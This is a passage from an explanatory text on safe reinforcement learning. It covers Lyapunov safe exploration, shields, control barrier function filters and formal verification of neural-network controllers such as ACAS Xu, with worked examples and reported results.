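Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the computed region lies inside the true region of attraction in every round. (This δ is unrelated to CPO's step size.) If δ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the model's error bounds are wrong somewhere. If they are right, a system that starts in the region and follows the policy never leaves it, however many episodes it runs. That is a much stronger statement than a failure probability of 5% per episode. It depends on these assumptions:

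| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The same action in the same state always has the same result | Random gusts, pushes and other people |
| Sensors reveal the whole state, with limited noise | Hidden wear or a blocked camera |
| The dynamics and the policy change gradually with the state, at no more than known rates | Sudden impacts, such as a foot striking the ground |
| The model's error bounds hold for all states and actions at once, with probability 1 − δ | An overconfident model |
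| For a Gaussian process, the unknown part of the dynamics is smooth, within a known bound | Behaviour more irregular than the engineers expected |
| The engineers have a suitable Lyapunov function | Tasks with no goal state to return to |
| An initial policy already returns the system to the goal from nearby | Learning from nothing |

An idealized version also provably explores nearly as much as any method could under the same restrictions. The practical version above lacks this second guarantee.

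The task in their experiment was to balance a simulated pendulum upright. The motor was too weak to bring the pendulum back once it leaned past a certain angle, and the initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region was much larger, the neural-network policy balanced the pendulum far better than the initial policy, and the pendulum had never fallen. The researchers knew the simulator's true dynamics, so they could confirm that the computed safe region lay inside the true one.

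The experiment did not fully meet the theorem's conditions. The theory's error bounds were wide enough that they would have slowed learning, so the researchers used two standard deviations instead. If the errors are normally distributed, such an interval misses the true value about one time in twenty at any single state, but the theorem needs the bounds to hold at all states at once. The pendulum's success is evidence that the method works, but the proven probability 1 − δ does not apply to that run.

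The grid also limits the method to small systems. A pendulum's state has two numbers, its angle and its speed. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested can move in 21 independent ways, so its state has at least 42 numbers. A grid with only ten values for each would have 10⁴² points.

### Choosing a method and noticing when its guarantee lapses

For a complicated agent that trains in a simulator and has frequent costs, PPO-Lagrangian or a method like CPO is a reasonable choice. The developers should report the worst-tenth cost as well as the average. The trained agent has no guarantee, so they still need fresh test episodes to bound its failure probability. If the agent has to learn on a real machine that has few state variables, moves smoothly and already has a safe controller, the Lyapunov method is worth its extra assumptions. Neither approach is enough for a complicated agent with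 rare catastrophic failures. Training can lower that agent's failure rate by penalizing events that precede a failure, and a filter that blocks unsafe actions can add protection while the agent runs.

An estimated cost that stays above the limit for several batches is the clearest warning sign in constrained training. A penalty that keeps growing, or frequent steps that only reduce cost, suggest that the algorithm cannot find a policy that meets the limit. A cost of zero in every batch is also a warning if the failure is known to be possible, because the constraint is no longer influencing training. Developers often remove random exploration from the policy before release. This changes the policy they constrained, so they have to measure its cost again.

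With the Lyapunov method, a single observation can show that an assumption is false. If v rises during a step inside the safe region, or the system leaves the region, either the error bounds were wrong or something outside the model disturbed the system. The same is true if a measured result falls outside the predicted range by more than sensor noise can explain. A new payload, a repaired joint or a worn motor also ends the guarantee, even if nothing unusual has happened yet, because the earlier data describe a different machine. The engineers should then stop exploring and fall back on the initial controller, after checking that it is still safe on the changed machine.

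## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs

A trained agent can still choose a dangerous action in a situation it rarely met during training. Engineers can guard against this with a filter that checks each proposed action before it reaches the machine and replaces it if it is unsafe. Because the filter checks actions rather than the network that produces them, it can be used even with a policy that is too large to analyse. The filter needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and its guarantee depends on that model.

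### Building a shield

When a system has finitely many states, engineers call such a filter a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one as follows:

1. Write the safety rule as a precise specification.
2. Build a simplified model of whatever matters for safety. For each state and action, the model lists every state that could come next, without probabilities.
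3. Find the states from which the right actions can keep the system safe for ever, whatever the environment does. To do this, start with all states that obey the rule, delete any state in which every action might lead to a forbidden or deleted state, and repeat until no more deletions are possible.
4. While the agent runs, permit an action only if every state it could lead to is one of those that remain.

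In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water leaves at 0 to 1 litre per second, and enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Within these rules, the agent tries to save energy.

This example can be worked by hand using whole litres and treating levels from 1 to 99 as safe. Suppose the valve is closed and the tank holds 94 litres. Opening the valve for one second raises the level to at most 96, which is safe, but the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 98 and then 100. Step 3 detects this by working backwards. It deletes the state "98 litres, one more second open" because the tank could overflow next, then deletes "96 litres, two more seconds open" because that can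 lead to the first. Opening the valve at 94 litres can lead to this second state, so the shield forbids it. The shield allows opening the valve at 93 litres because the level would reach at most 95, 97 and then 99.

The level can fall by three litres before the agent may reopen a closed valve, so the shield lets the agent close the valve only at 4 litres or more. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent can switch the valve whenever the three-second rule allows. The full calculation covers 602 states, and a computer built the shield in less than a second.

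A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Engineers can add the second kind to a trained agent. If they use it during training, they have to keep it afterwards, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues note that this is true even if the agent receives a penalty for each correction.

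In one experiment, a simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing and did not change the agent's performance. A shield therefore need not reduce reward if good policies exist within the rules.

### Risk per step and risk per episode

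The water-tank shield forbids any action that could lead to an unavoidable failure, however unlikely. In many systems this would rule out nearly every useful action. A car could not drive in traffic, because another driver could swerve into it at any time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that permit some risk. In tests on Pac-Man and a service-robot task, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn than unshielded ones.

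A shield that limits the risk of each step can still allow a high risk over a whole episode. Suppose a shield permits any action with at most a 1% chance of immediate failure. Each search on a low battery gives the can-collecting robot a 1% chance of running flat, so the shield permits every such search. Over 100 of these searches, the chance of at least one flat battery is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total risk to 1%, the shield would have to limit the risk of each search to about 0.01%.

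Look-ahead helps only if it covers enough steps. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to choose between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous. The shield permitted an action if the agent could then keep its risk below 5% over a fixed number of steps. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, as many as with no shield. With 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

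Even a shield that knows all the probabilities cannot always enforce a limit on failure without interfering with agents that already meet it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small example. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on failure is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would take it in both always fails. The shield cannot tell these agents apart because it sees only the room the agent actually enters. It must therefore block the fatal action in at least one room to stop the unsafe agent, and doing so interferes with a safe agent that would take the action only in that room.

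Heck and colleagues also tested shields that make assumptions about what the agent would have done elsewhere. Pessimistic shields assume the worst and enforce the limit, but in the experiments they permitted only the actions a traditional shield would. Optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and their safety guarantee is weak. A third design starts strict and permits more as it processes records of what agents did in particular situations. It remains safe and permits much more than the pessimistic shield, but it can need many records.

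Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the agent a risk budget for the whole episode. Before each step, the agent chooses an action and a budget for every state that might come next. Two rules apply:

- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget.
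- No state's budget may be lower than the smallest failure probability achievable from that state.

A failed state has a failure probability of 1, so it needs a budget of 1. Because the average budget cannot rise, the probability of reaching a failed state cannot exceed the initial budget. In the two-room example, the agent must divide its budget before it knows which room it will enter. It can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, or 0.5 to each, but it cannot assign 1 to both.

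The same calculation works for the can-collecting robot. Suppose it starts a two-period episode with a high battery and a budget of 0.0005. The first search leaves the battery high with probability 0.9, in which case the robot cannot fail in the remaining period. It can therefore save its whole budget for the low-battery case, where the budget becomes 0.0005/0.1 = 0.005. A search on a low battery has a risk of 0.01, so the robot may search half the time, as in the constrained MDP with the same limit. The shield enforces the limit during and after training. The proof requires a finite model and the true probabilities of all transitions that matter for safety.

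### Filters for continuous motion

The positions and speeds of cars, aircraft and robot arms vary continuously, so engineers cannot list their states. Instead they use a barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the allowed region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require that at every moment

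ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. Some earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which stopped a system from approaching the edge even when it had plenty of room. If α(h) = γh for some positive constant γ, then h can fall no faster than an exponential curve, as *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explains. Such a curve approaches zero without ever crossing it.

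Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall and directly controls the speed u at which it approaches. At distance d, let h = d − 0.5, so that ḣ = −u. With γ equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ d − 0.5. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away, but only at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. If the agent requests 1.5 metres per second at 1 metre, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 metres per second.

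A machine with several motors usually has many safe actions, and the filter chooses the one nearest to the agent's proposal. The usual method assumes dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes without control and g describes the effect of the action u. The filter then solves this problem at each control step:

minimize ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

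The left side of the constraint is ḣ written out. The problem is a quadratic program, which is quick to solve. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives an explicit solution for the case with a single constraint and no limits on u. If the proposed action meets the constraint, the filter keeps it. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest correction that meets the constraint, in the direction that raises h most efficiently.

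Ames and colleagues applied the method to simulated cruise control, with a safe following distance as a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed as a soft one. When the car in front is slower than the chosen speed, the controller slows down to keep a safe distance.

The barrier function has to allow for a machine's limited braking and steering. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If h measures only the distance to an obstacle, a car 30 metres away still counts as safe, although it can no longer avoid a crash. Subtracting the stopping distance from h fixes this, but if a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres and the guarantee fails. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the optimization may have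 no solution when safety and actuator limits conflict. They provide tests that engineers can run in advance, but only for linear systems.

Engineers must also bound the disturbances. If the floor can slide the robot towards the wall at up to 0.1 metres per second, the filter has to lower the permitted speed by the same amount. When disturbances are random and have no upper limit, a barrier function can only bound the probability of failure. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not rise on average while the system is inside. If the function's value starts at 0.01, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving the safe region, for the same reason that a risk budget works.

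With normally distributed disturbances and a bounded safe region, however, such a barrier function cannot start below 1, because a disturbance large enough to drive the system out is always possible and, over unlimited time, will almost certainly occur. Engineers then have to state the guarantee for a fixed period. They can also train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, but they must then verify that it meets the required condition at every state.

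### Learning the probabilities from data

Engineers rarely know the exact transition probabilities that a risk-budget shield requires. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from samples. They run each action many times in each state of a simulator and calculate a range for the probability of each possible next state. The shield then assumes the most dangerous probabilities within those ranges. If every range contains the true value, any policy the shield permits stays within the failure limit. The confidence that all the ranges are correct is 95% in the experiments, so this is a PAC guarantee.

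The experiments compared the robust shield with a simpler one that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. They used two versions each of three tasks: filling a media-streaming buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and playing a small Pac-Man game. The robust shield met the safety limit wherever it could be built, while the simpler shield often broke the limit with small or moderate amounts of data. The robust shield earned less reward when data were scarce, but approached the reward of a shield with the true probabilities as data accumulated. In a version of Pac-Man where actions sometimes misfired, the smallest samples gave ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

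These tests offer little evidence about rare failures. Four of the six tasks allowed failure in up to half of all episodes, and the strictest limit was 1%. The researchers measured safety on 15 episodes in each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability was below 6.4%. The main support for the robust shield is therefore its proof.

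Rare events also limit what the shield can learn. If an action has succeeded 1,000 times out of 1,000 in some state, the rule of three bounds its risk at about 0.3%. Over 100 such steps, the total risk could be 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26%. Bounding the total risk at 1% would take about 30,000 safe observations of each action in each state on the path. The requirement is even higher in practice, because the method has to divide its 5% chance of error among all the ranges. With 10,000 ranges, 1,000 safe observations bound the risk of each action at about 1.3%, so the total risk over 100 steps could be 72%.

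The robust shield's guarantee covers every policy the shield permits, including those the agent tries during training, but it requires data on every action in every state. The Pac-Man model has 4,624 states even without the coins, which do not affect safety, so a thousand samples of each action in each state would total more than 4.6 million per action. Random testing needs far less data to reach a bound, but that bound covers only one fixed policy.

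Engineers can avoid most of this burden if they know which transitions are impossible. If the can-collecting robot's full battery reliably lasts eight hours and the controller ends every search after one hour, the engineers can set the probability that a search empties a high battery to zero without any samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test their method with this kind of knowledge and with the weaker assumption that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 300 safe observations are enough to rule out a particular failure with 95% confidence. A 1% minimum is unsuitable for an agent that must rarely fail, because it excludes the possibility of one-in-a-million failures.

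The table compares what engineers must know to use each filter.

| Filter | What engineers must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional shield | Every state that could follow each action | No failure |
| Risk-budget shield | The probability of each transition that matters for safety | Failure probability per episode at most p |
| Robust shield | Samples of every action in every state, plus which transitions are possible or their minimum probability | Failure probability at most p, with a stated confidence in the data |
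| Barrier-function filter | Equations of motion, largest disturbance and actuator limits | No failure, if the filter can always find a permitted action |

### How filters fail and what they cost

A shield with a wrong model can allow dangerous actions. Suppose the water tank's inlet can deliver 2.5 litres per second instead of 2. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, but three seconds later the level could be 100.5. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that match the model, so once something happens that the model rules out, the shield no longer restricts the agent. Engineers therefore need a separate monitor that detects the mismatch and switches control to a safe backup.

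Even with a correct model, a shield can allow unsafe actions if it has the wrong information about the current state. If the tank's gauge reads 3 litres too low, a shield with a limit of 93 litres will let the agent open the valve when the tank holds 96. If engineers know the gauge can be off by that much, they can lower the limit to 90. In the Seaquest experiment, the agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator. Outside a simulator, a shield has to rely on sensors, which can fail along with the agent's perception.

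When no available action is safe enough, the shield that Brorholt and colleagues tested permits any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's, so the 5% limit no longer applies. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the shield used this fallback most of the time, and the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes. Developers should therefore report how often a shield falls back, because the stated limit does not cover those episodes.

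A cautious filter can also prevent the agent from doing its job. The barrier-function filter may stop a robot in front of an obstacle because the nearest safe action is to stand still, even though the robot could go around. Simulations in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) show robots settling at such points, where they are safe but never reach their goals.

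A cautious learned shield can also block the exploration that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of training steps when it explores at random. In two of their five tasks, agents that had to obey the shield on every training step missed better routes. Ignoring the shield allows unsafe actions during training, so this method does not suit a machine on which a single mistake could be fatal.

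Their hardest task shows how much a shield can reduce reward. An agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it, and the later checkpoints were riskier. One shield knew the true transition probabilities, while the others learned them during training. All the shields had a risk limit of 5% over the look-ahead period. The figures are averages over 100 training runs.

| Shield | Look-ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
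|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 100 steps | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned | 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned | 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Learned | 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned | 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Even with the true probabilities, the shield reduced the reward by about a third. Much of that loss was unavoidable, since the unshielded agent earned its reward by crashing in almost every episode. When the shield had to learn the probabilities, the remaining reward fell by more than half, at about the same level of safety. When the researchers updated the learned shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the agent had no unsafe episodes, but its average reward was −2.32.

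## Proving that a trained policy is safe

Engineers can analyse a trained policy before release and try to prove that it will not fail from any permitted starting state. If they succeed, the policy's failure probability is zero under the proof's assumptions, and the agent doesn't need a filter on its actions. The proof applies only to the exact network they analysed, so they have to repeat the analysis after any retraining.

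### One output or the whole loop

The simplest proofs concern a single run of the network. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a property that the output should have, and a program called a verifier searches the range for an input that violates the property. If the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a tiny network whose two inputs each lie between 0 and 1. Passing these ranges through the network layer by layer shows that the output lies between −5 and 9, so it never exceeds 10. The same calculation cannot show that the output stays below 5, even if it does, because the computed range may be wider than the true one. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges gives tighter bounds but more cases to check.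 Verifying a network is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every network. However, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that verifiers running on graphics processors now scale to large networks.

A proof about one output does not establish that an agent is safe when it acts repeatedly. For example, researchers often check that a collision-avoidance network advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that this property does not make the aircraft safe. The turn may come too late, or the network may change its advice a second later. A closed-loop proof covers both the policy and its environment for the whole episode, so it also needs equations for how the environment responds to each action.

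### Reachable sets, forwards and backwards

Most closed-loop proofs compute reachable sets. The verifier begins with the set of all permitted starting states, bounds the actions the policy could take from them, bounds the states that could follow, and repeats this for each step. If none of the resulting sets contains a failure state, no permitted starting state leads to failure within the period analysed.

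*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact set of states a system can reach is generally intractable when the policy is a neural network and the dynamics are nonlinear, so verifiers compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no failure states, the system cannot reach one. If it does contain failure states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach them.

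Take the robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. Suppose its policy sets the approach speed to d − 0.5 metres per second, where d is the distance to the wall, and updates the speed every half second. The next distance is then

d − 0.5 × (d − 0.5) = 0.5d + 0.25.

If the robot starts 1 to 2 metres away, it will be 0.75 to 1.25 metres away after one step, and it never gets closer than 0.5 metres. But a verifier that analyses the policy and the motion separately finds only that the speed is between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. It must allow for a robot that starts 1 metre away and moves at 1.5 metres per second, even though the policy never chooses that speed there. The verifier therefore computes a distance of 0.25 to 1.75 metres after one step and fails to prove that the policy is safe, although it is.

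Splitting the starting range into 1 to 1.5 metres and 1.5 to 2 metres fixes the first step, because the computed distances are then all at least 0.5 metres. The errors compound over many steps. The true range halves in width at each step, while the computed range becomes 1.5 times as wide, so after ten steps without further splitting the computed range would be almost 58 times its original width. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early tools often had large errors of this kind. Akinwande and colleagues reduce these errors by analysing the policy and the motion in one calculation, which keeps track of how each action depends on the state.

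In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) applied forward analysis to ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They assumed that both aircraft flew at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, and that the other aircraft first appeared 8,000 feet away. They divided its possible positions and headings into 198,764 cells. For each second of flight, they bounded where the aircraft could be, listed every instruction the network might give there, and followed each possibility. If a cell failed, they split it into eight smaller ones, and they split any of those that failed once more.

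After 12 days of computing, Clavière and colleagues had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the possible starting positions and headings. This figure is not the probability of a safe flight. The proof may have failed for the other 9.7% because some of those starts lead to collisions, or only because of overestimation. They suggest switching to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in the unproved 9.7%.

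A verifier can also work backwards. It starts from the failure states, finds every state that could lead to them in one step, then every state that could lead to those, and so on. If it runs out of new states without reaching a permitted starting state, failure is impossible. This approach ignores the many harmless states, but it is difficult because the verifier has to work out which earlier states would have made the network choose a given action. Most methods for neural-network controllers only work forwards, according to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which combines both directions and reports better performance.

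### A proof attempt that found collisions

Bak and Tran used backward analysis on the neural-network version of ACAS Xu. The original design stored its policy in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Once a second, one of these networks advises the aircraft to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or to do nothing. The networks' inputs include the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds, and the time until the two are at the same altitude.

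To make the analysis finite, Bak and Tran changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. All the states in one grid cell then produce the same advice. The proof works as follows:

1. Divide all collision states into cells. A collision here means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision.
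2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advice then in force.
3. Run the network on each grid cell in that earlier set, and discard the cells where it would have given different advice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining states. If none remain, the collision cannot happen. If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it is a valid start, so the rounded system can crash.

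The method only has to run the network, so it works for networks of any size or type. If it finds a path to a collision, it runs the original system, without rounding, from the same starting state. If the original system avoids the collision, the method makes the grid finer and repeats the search. This process provably ends in either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

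The first attempt covered the system's whole operating range, with 1,267,200 cells of collision states. It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original system also led to collisions from the same starting states. In one case, the other aircraft approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the system's own aircraft flew at 114. The slower aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path and would have avoided a collision without the system, but the system commanded a turn that brought it back.

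Another collision involved a slower aircraft, approaching at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the direction to it crossed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision, which gives engineers a specific fault to fix.

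Because many of the collisions happened when the own aircraft was slow, Bak and Tran next restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in all 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The result is narrow because those speeds, roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour, are faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and a finer search found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

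### What random testing found on the same system

Bak and Tran also tested the original system on random cases, drawing directions, headings and speeds uniformly from their full ranges. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with the aircraft starting at different altitudes. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 collisions each, and the different-altitude batches averaged 0.07. The random tests missed the more extreme collisions.

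| Speed in a collision, in feet per second | Random tests | Backward analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, same altitude | 452 | 882 |
| Fastest own aircraft, different starting altitudes | 343 | 964 |
| Slowest other aircraft, same altitude | 928 | 390 |

With different starting altitudes, about 93% of batches would contain no collisions. By the rule of three, a tester with one such batch could claim a failure probability of at most two in a million. The claim would be correct, since the measured rate was about one in 21 million, but the tester would not know that the system sometimes steers an aircraft into a collision. Neither experiment measured the risk in real traffic. The backward analysis does not estimate frequencies, and the other experiment used evenly distributed speeds and angles, which real encounters do not have.

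Unlike the stress test of the earlier ACAS X prototype, the backward analysis can also show that a collision is impossible. Bak and Tran showed this for the fast aircraft, at least in the rounded system and under their assumptions.

### What the proof assumes

The proof for fast aircraft depends on the following conditions.

| Assumption | How it could fail in flight |
|---|---|
| Sensors measure positions, speeds and headings perfectly | A small error changes the advice |
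| The aircraft follows each instruction exactly and at once | It takes time to start or finish a turn |
| The other aircraft flies straight at constant speed | Its pilot turns, perhaps to avoid the collision |
| The system's own aircraft also keeps a constant speed | It slows down in the turn |
| Each encounter starts more than 60,760 feet apart | The other aircraft takes off nearby, or the sensors detect it late |
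| Checking for collisions once a second is enough | At a closing speed of 2,400 feet per second, the aircraft can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in 0.4 seconds |
| The network receives rounded inputs | The original network gives different advice for some states in a cell |

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and an aircraft that obeyed instantly. Real flights are harder, so the collisions they found are more convincing but their safety proof is weaker.

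Engineers can remove the last assumption by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, so that it runs the same system they proved safe. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance slightly. They also say that enlarging the sets could extend the analysis to the moments between checks. Clavière and colleagues' forward analysis already covers every moment, but only at one pair of speeds.

The backward method is also faster partly because it simplifies the problem. An earlier analysis of a similar but simpler system took 227 processor-hours. At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's method took about a minute on their server, or at most about two processor-hours. But the earlier method could allow for sensor errors, imprecise turns and slow pilots.

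### Training a certificate and checking it

A reachable-set proof often covers only a fixed period. Engineers can use a barrier function or a Lyapunov function to cover unlimited time. These functions, called certificates, are hard to find by hand, so researchers increasingly train neural networks to represent them.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) first train the network to give high values at sampled safe states and negative values at unsafe ones. They then add a penalty wherever the barrier condition fails. Training checks only the sampled states, so a verifier must still check all the states between them.

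The verifier divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalent in higher dimensions, and computes linear bounds on the barrier function and its slope in each region. A region passes if even the least favourable bounds meet the barrier condition. If even the most favourable bounds violate it, the certificate is wrong. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region in two and checks each half. Verification took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds in two of the tests, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal, a general-purpose solver. Verifying the largest network, which had 512 neurons in its hidden layers, took 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The slowest test took 36 minutes and involved about three million regions.

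This check shows that each state inside the certified region has at least one safe action. That is enough to build a filter, but to prove that a trained policy will choose a safe action, engineers have to put the policy's own actions into the barrier condition.

Trained certificates need checking because they are often wrong. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, tested 24 and found that seven were invalid. The certificates were networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network consists of flat pieces, so the edge of its safe region does too. The method lists every piece along the edge and checks that the system never moves outwards across any of them. Unlike an overestimate, this condition is exact, so a violation proves that the certificate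 is wrong.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines training with checking by computing the certificate's conditions over whole sets of states instead of samples. If the training error reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate check.

### How large a system these methods can handle

The number of state variables usually limits a proof more than the computer's speed. In Ren and colleagues' tests, checking a certificate with 20 neurons for a six-variable system took about 5,000 times as long as checking one with 32 neurons for a two-variable system. Larger networks also take longer to check. For a four-variable system, increasing the certificate from 16 to 48 neurons multiplied the time by about 1,000. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a faster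 verifier that runs on graphics processors, but the computation it requires still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

Some recent methods handle far larger systems by making stronger assumptions. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) presents certificates for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The method requires the system to be monotone, meaning that raising any state variable now never lowers any variable later. In a monotone traffic model, adding cars to one road never leads to fewer cars on another. If the most crowded state in a range is safe, every other state in the range is safe too, so the verifier needs to simulate only a few extreme cases. A humanoid's balance is probably not monotone, because leaning further forward can trigger a correction that tips the body backward.

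Other results on large systems are not proofs. *SCORE* (2026) compares methods on a family of linear systems. Those that combined neural networks with exact solvers failed beyond two variables, and an algebraic method called sum-of-squares programming reached its limit at 20. SCORE's own method handled 500, but it searches for violations at random and estimates statistically how bad the worst one could be. These limits reflect the tools more than the difficulty of the problem, since engineers can establish the stability of a linear system with standard matrix calculations.

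| Method | Largest reported system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | 4 variables, certificate with 128 neurons | Proof that a safe action exists |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 variables, certificate with 20–24 neurons | Exact proof or refutation |
| *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* | 13,659 variables | Proof, for monotone systems |
| *SCORE* | 500 variables | Statistical evidence |

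None of these results covers an agent like the simulated humanoid, which has at least 42 state variables. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still called scalability "the central obstacle", because the best closed-loop verifiers cannot yet handle the networks and dynamics of typical autonomous machines. For such agents, engineers may be able to prove properties of a smaller component, such as a backup controller, and test the rest.

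### Certificates written by AI

Finding a certificate and proving that it works both take expertise. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) uses a language model for both tasks. The model proposes a formula for the certificate and, if the system needs one, a controller. The software turns the safety conditions into separate mathematical statements and tests them on sample states. It sends most statements to automatic solvers with a 30-second limit. If the solvers cannot settle a statement, or it is unsuitable for them, the model tries to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. When an attempt fails, the model receives the error message or counterexample and tries again.

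In one example, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The model proposed the barrier function B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1, and a controller that pushes the system inwards. The software then had to prove four statements:

- The controller never exceeds its limits.
- All the starting states lie inside the circle.
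- All the forbidden states lie outside it.
- Wherever the system is on the circle, it moves inwards.

Solvers proved the first three statements but could not settle the last, which involves a cosine, before running out of time. The model's first two Lean proofs of it contained errors, but the third was correct. It shows that on the circle, the controller contributes at least 1 to the rate at which B rises. The system's own motion can reduce that rate by at most 0.7, so B rises there at a rate of at least 0.3 and the system cannot leave the circle.

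Cao, Song and colleagues tested the method on 105 problems, of which 25 had five or more state variables. It produced verified certificates for 81 problems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt and no feedback, 57 when it used only solvers, and 60 when it used only Lean. The full run took two and a half hours. Of the 296 statements behind the 81 certificates, solvers proved 253 and Lean proved the other 43.

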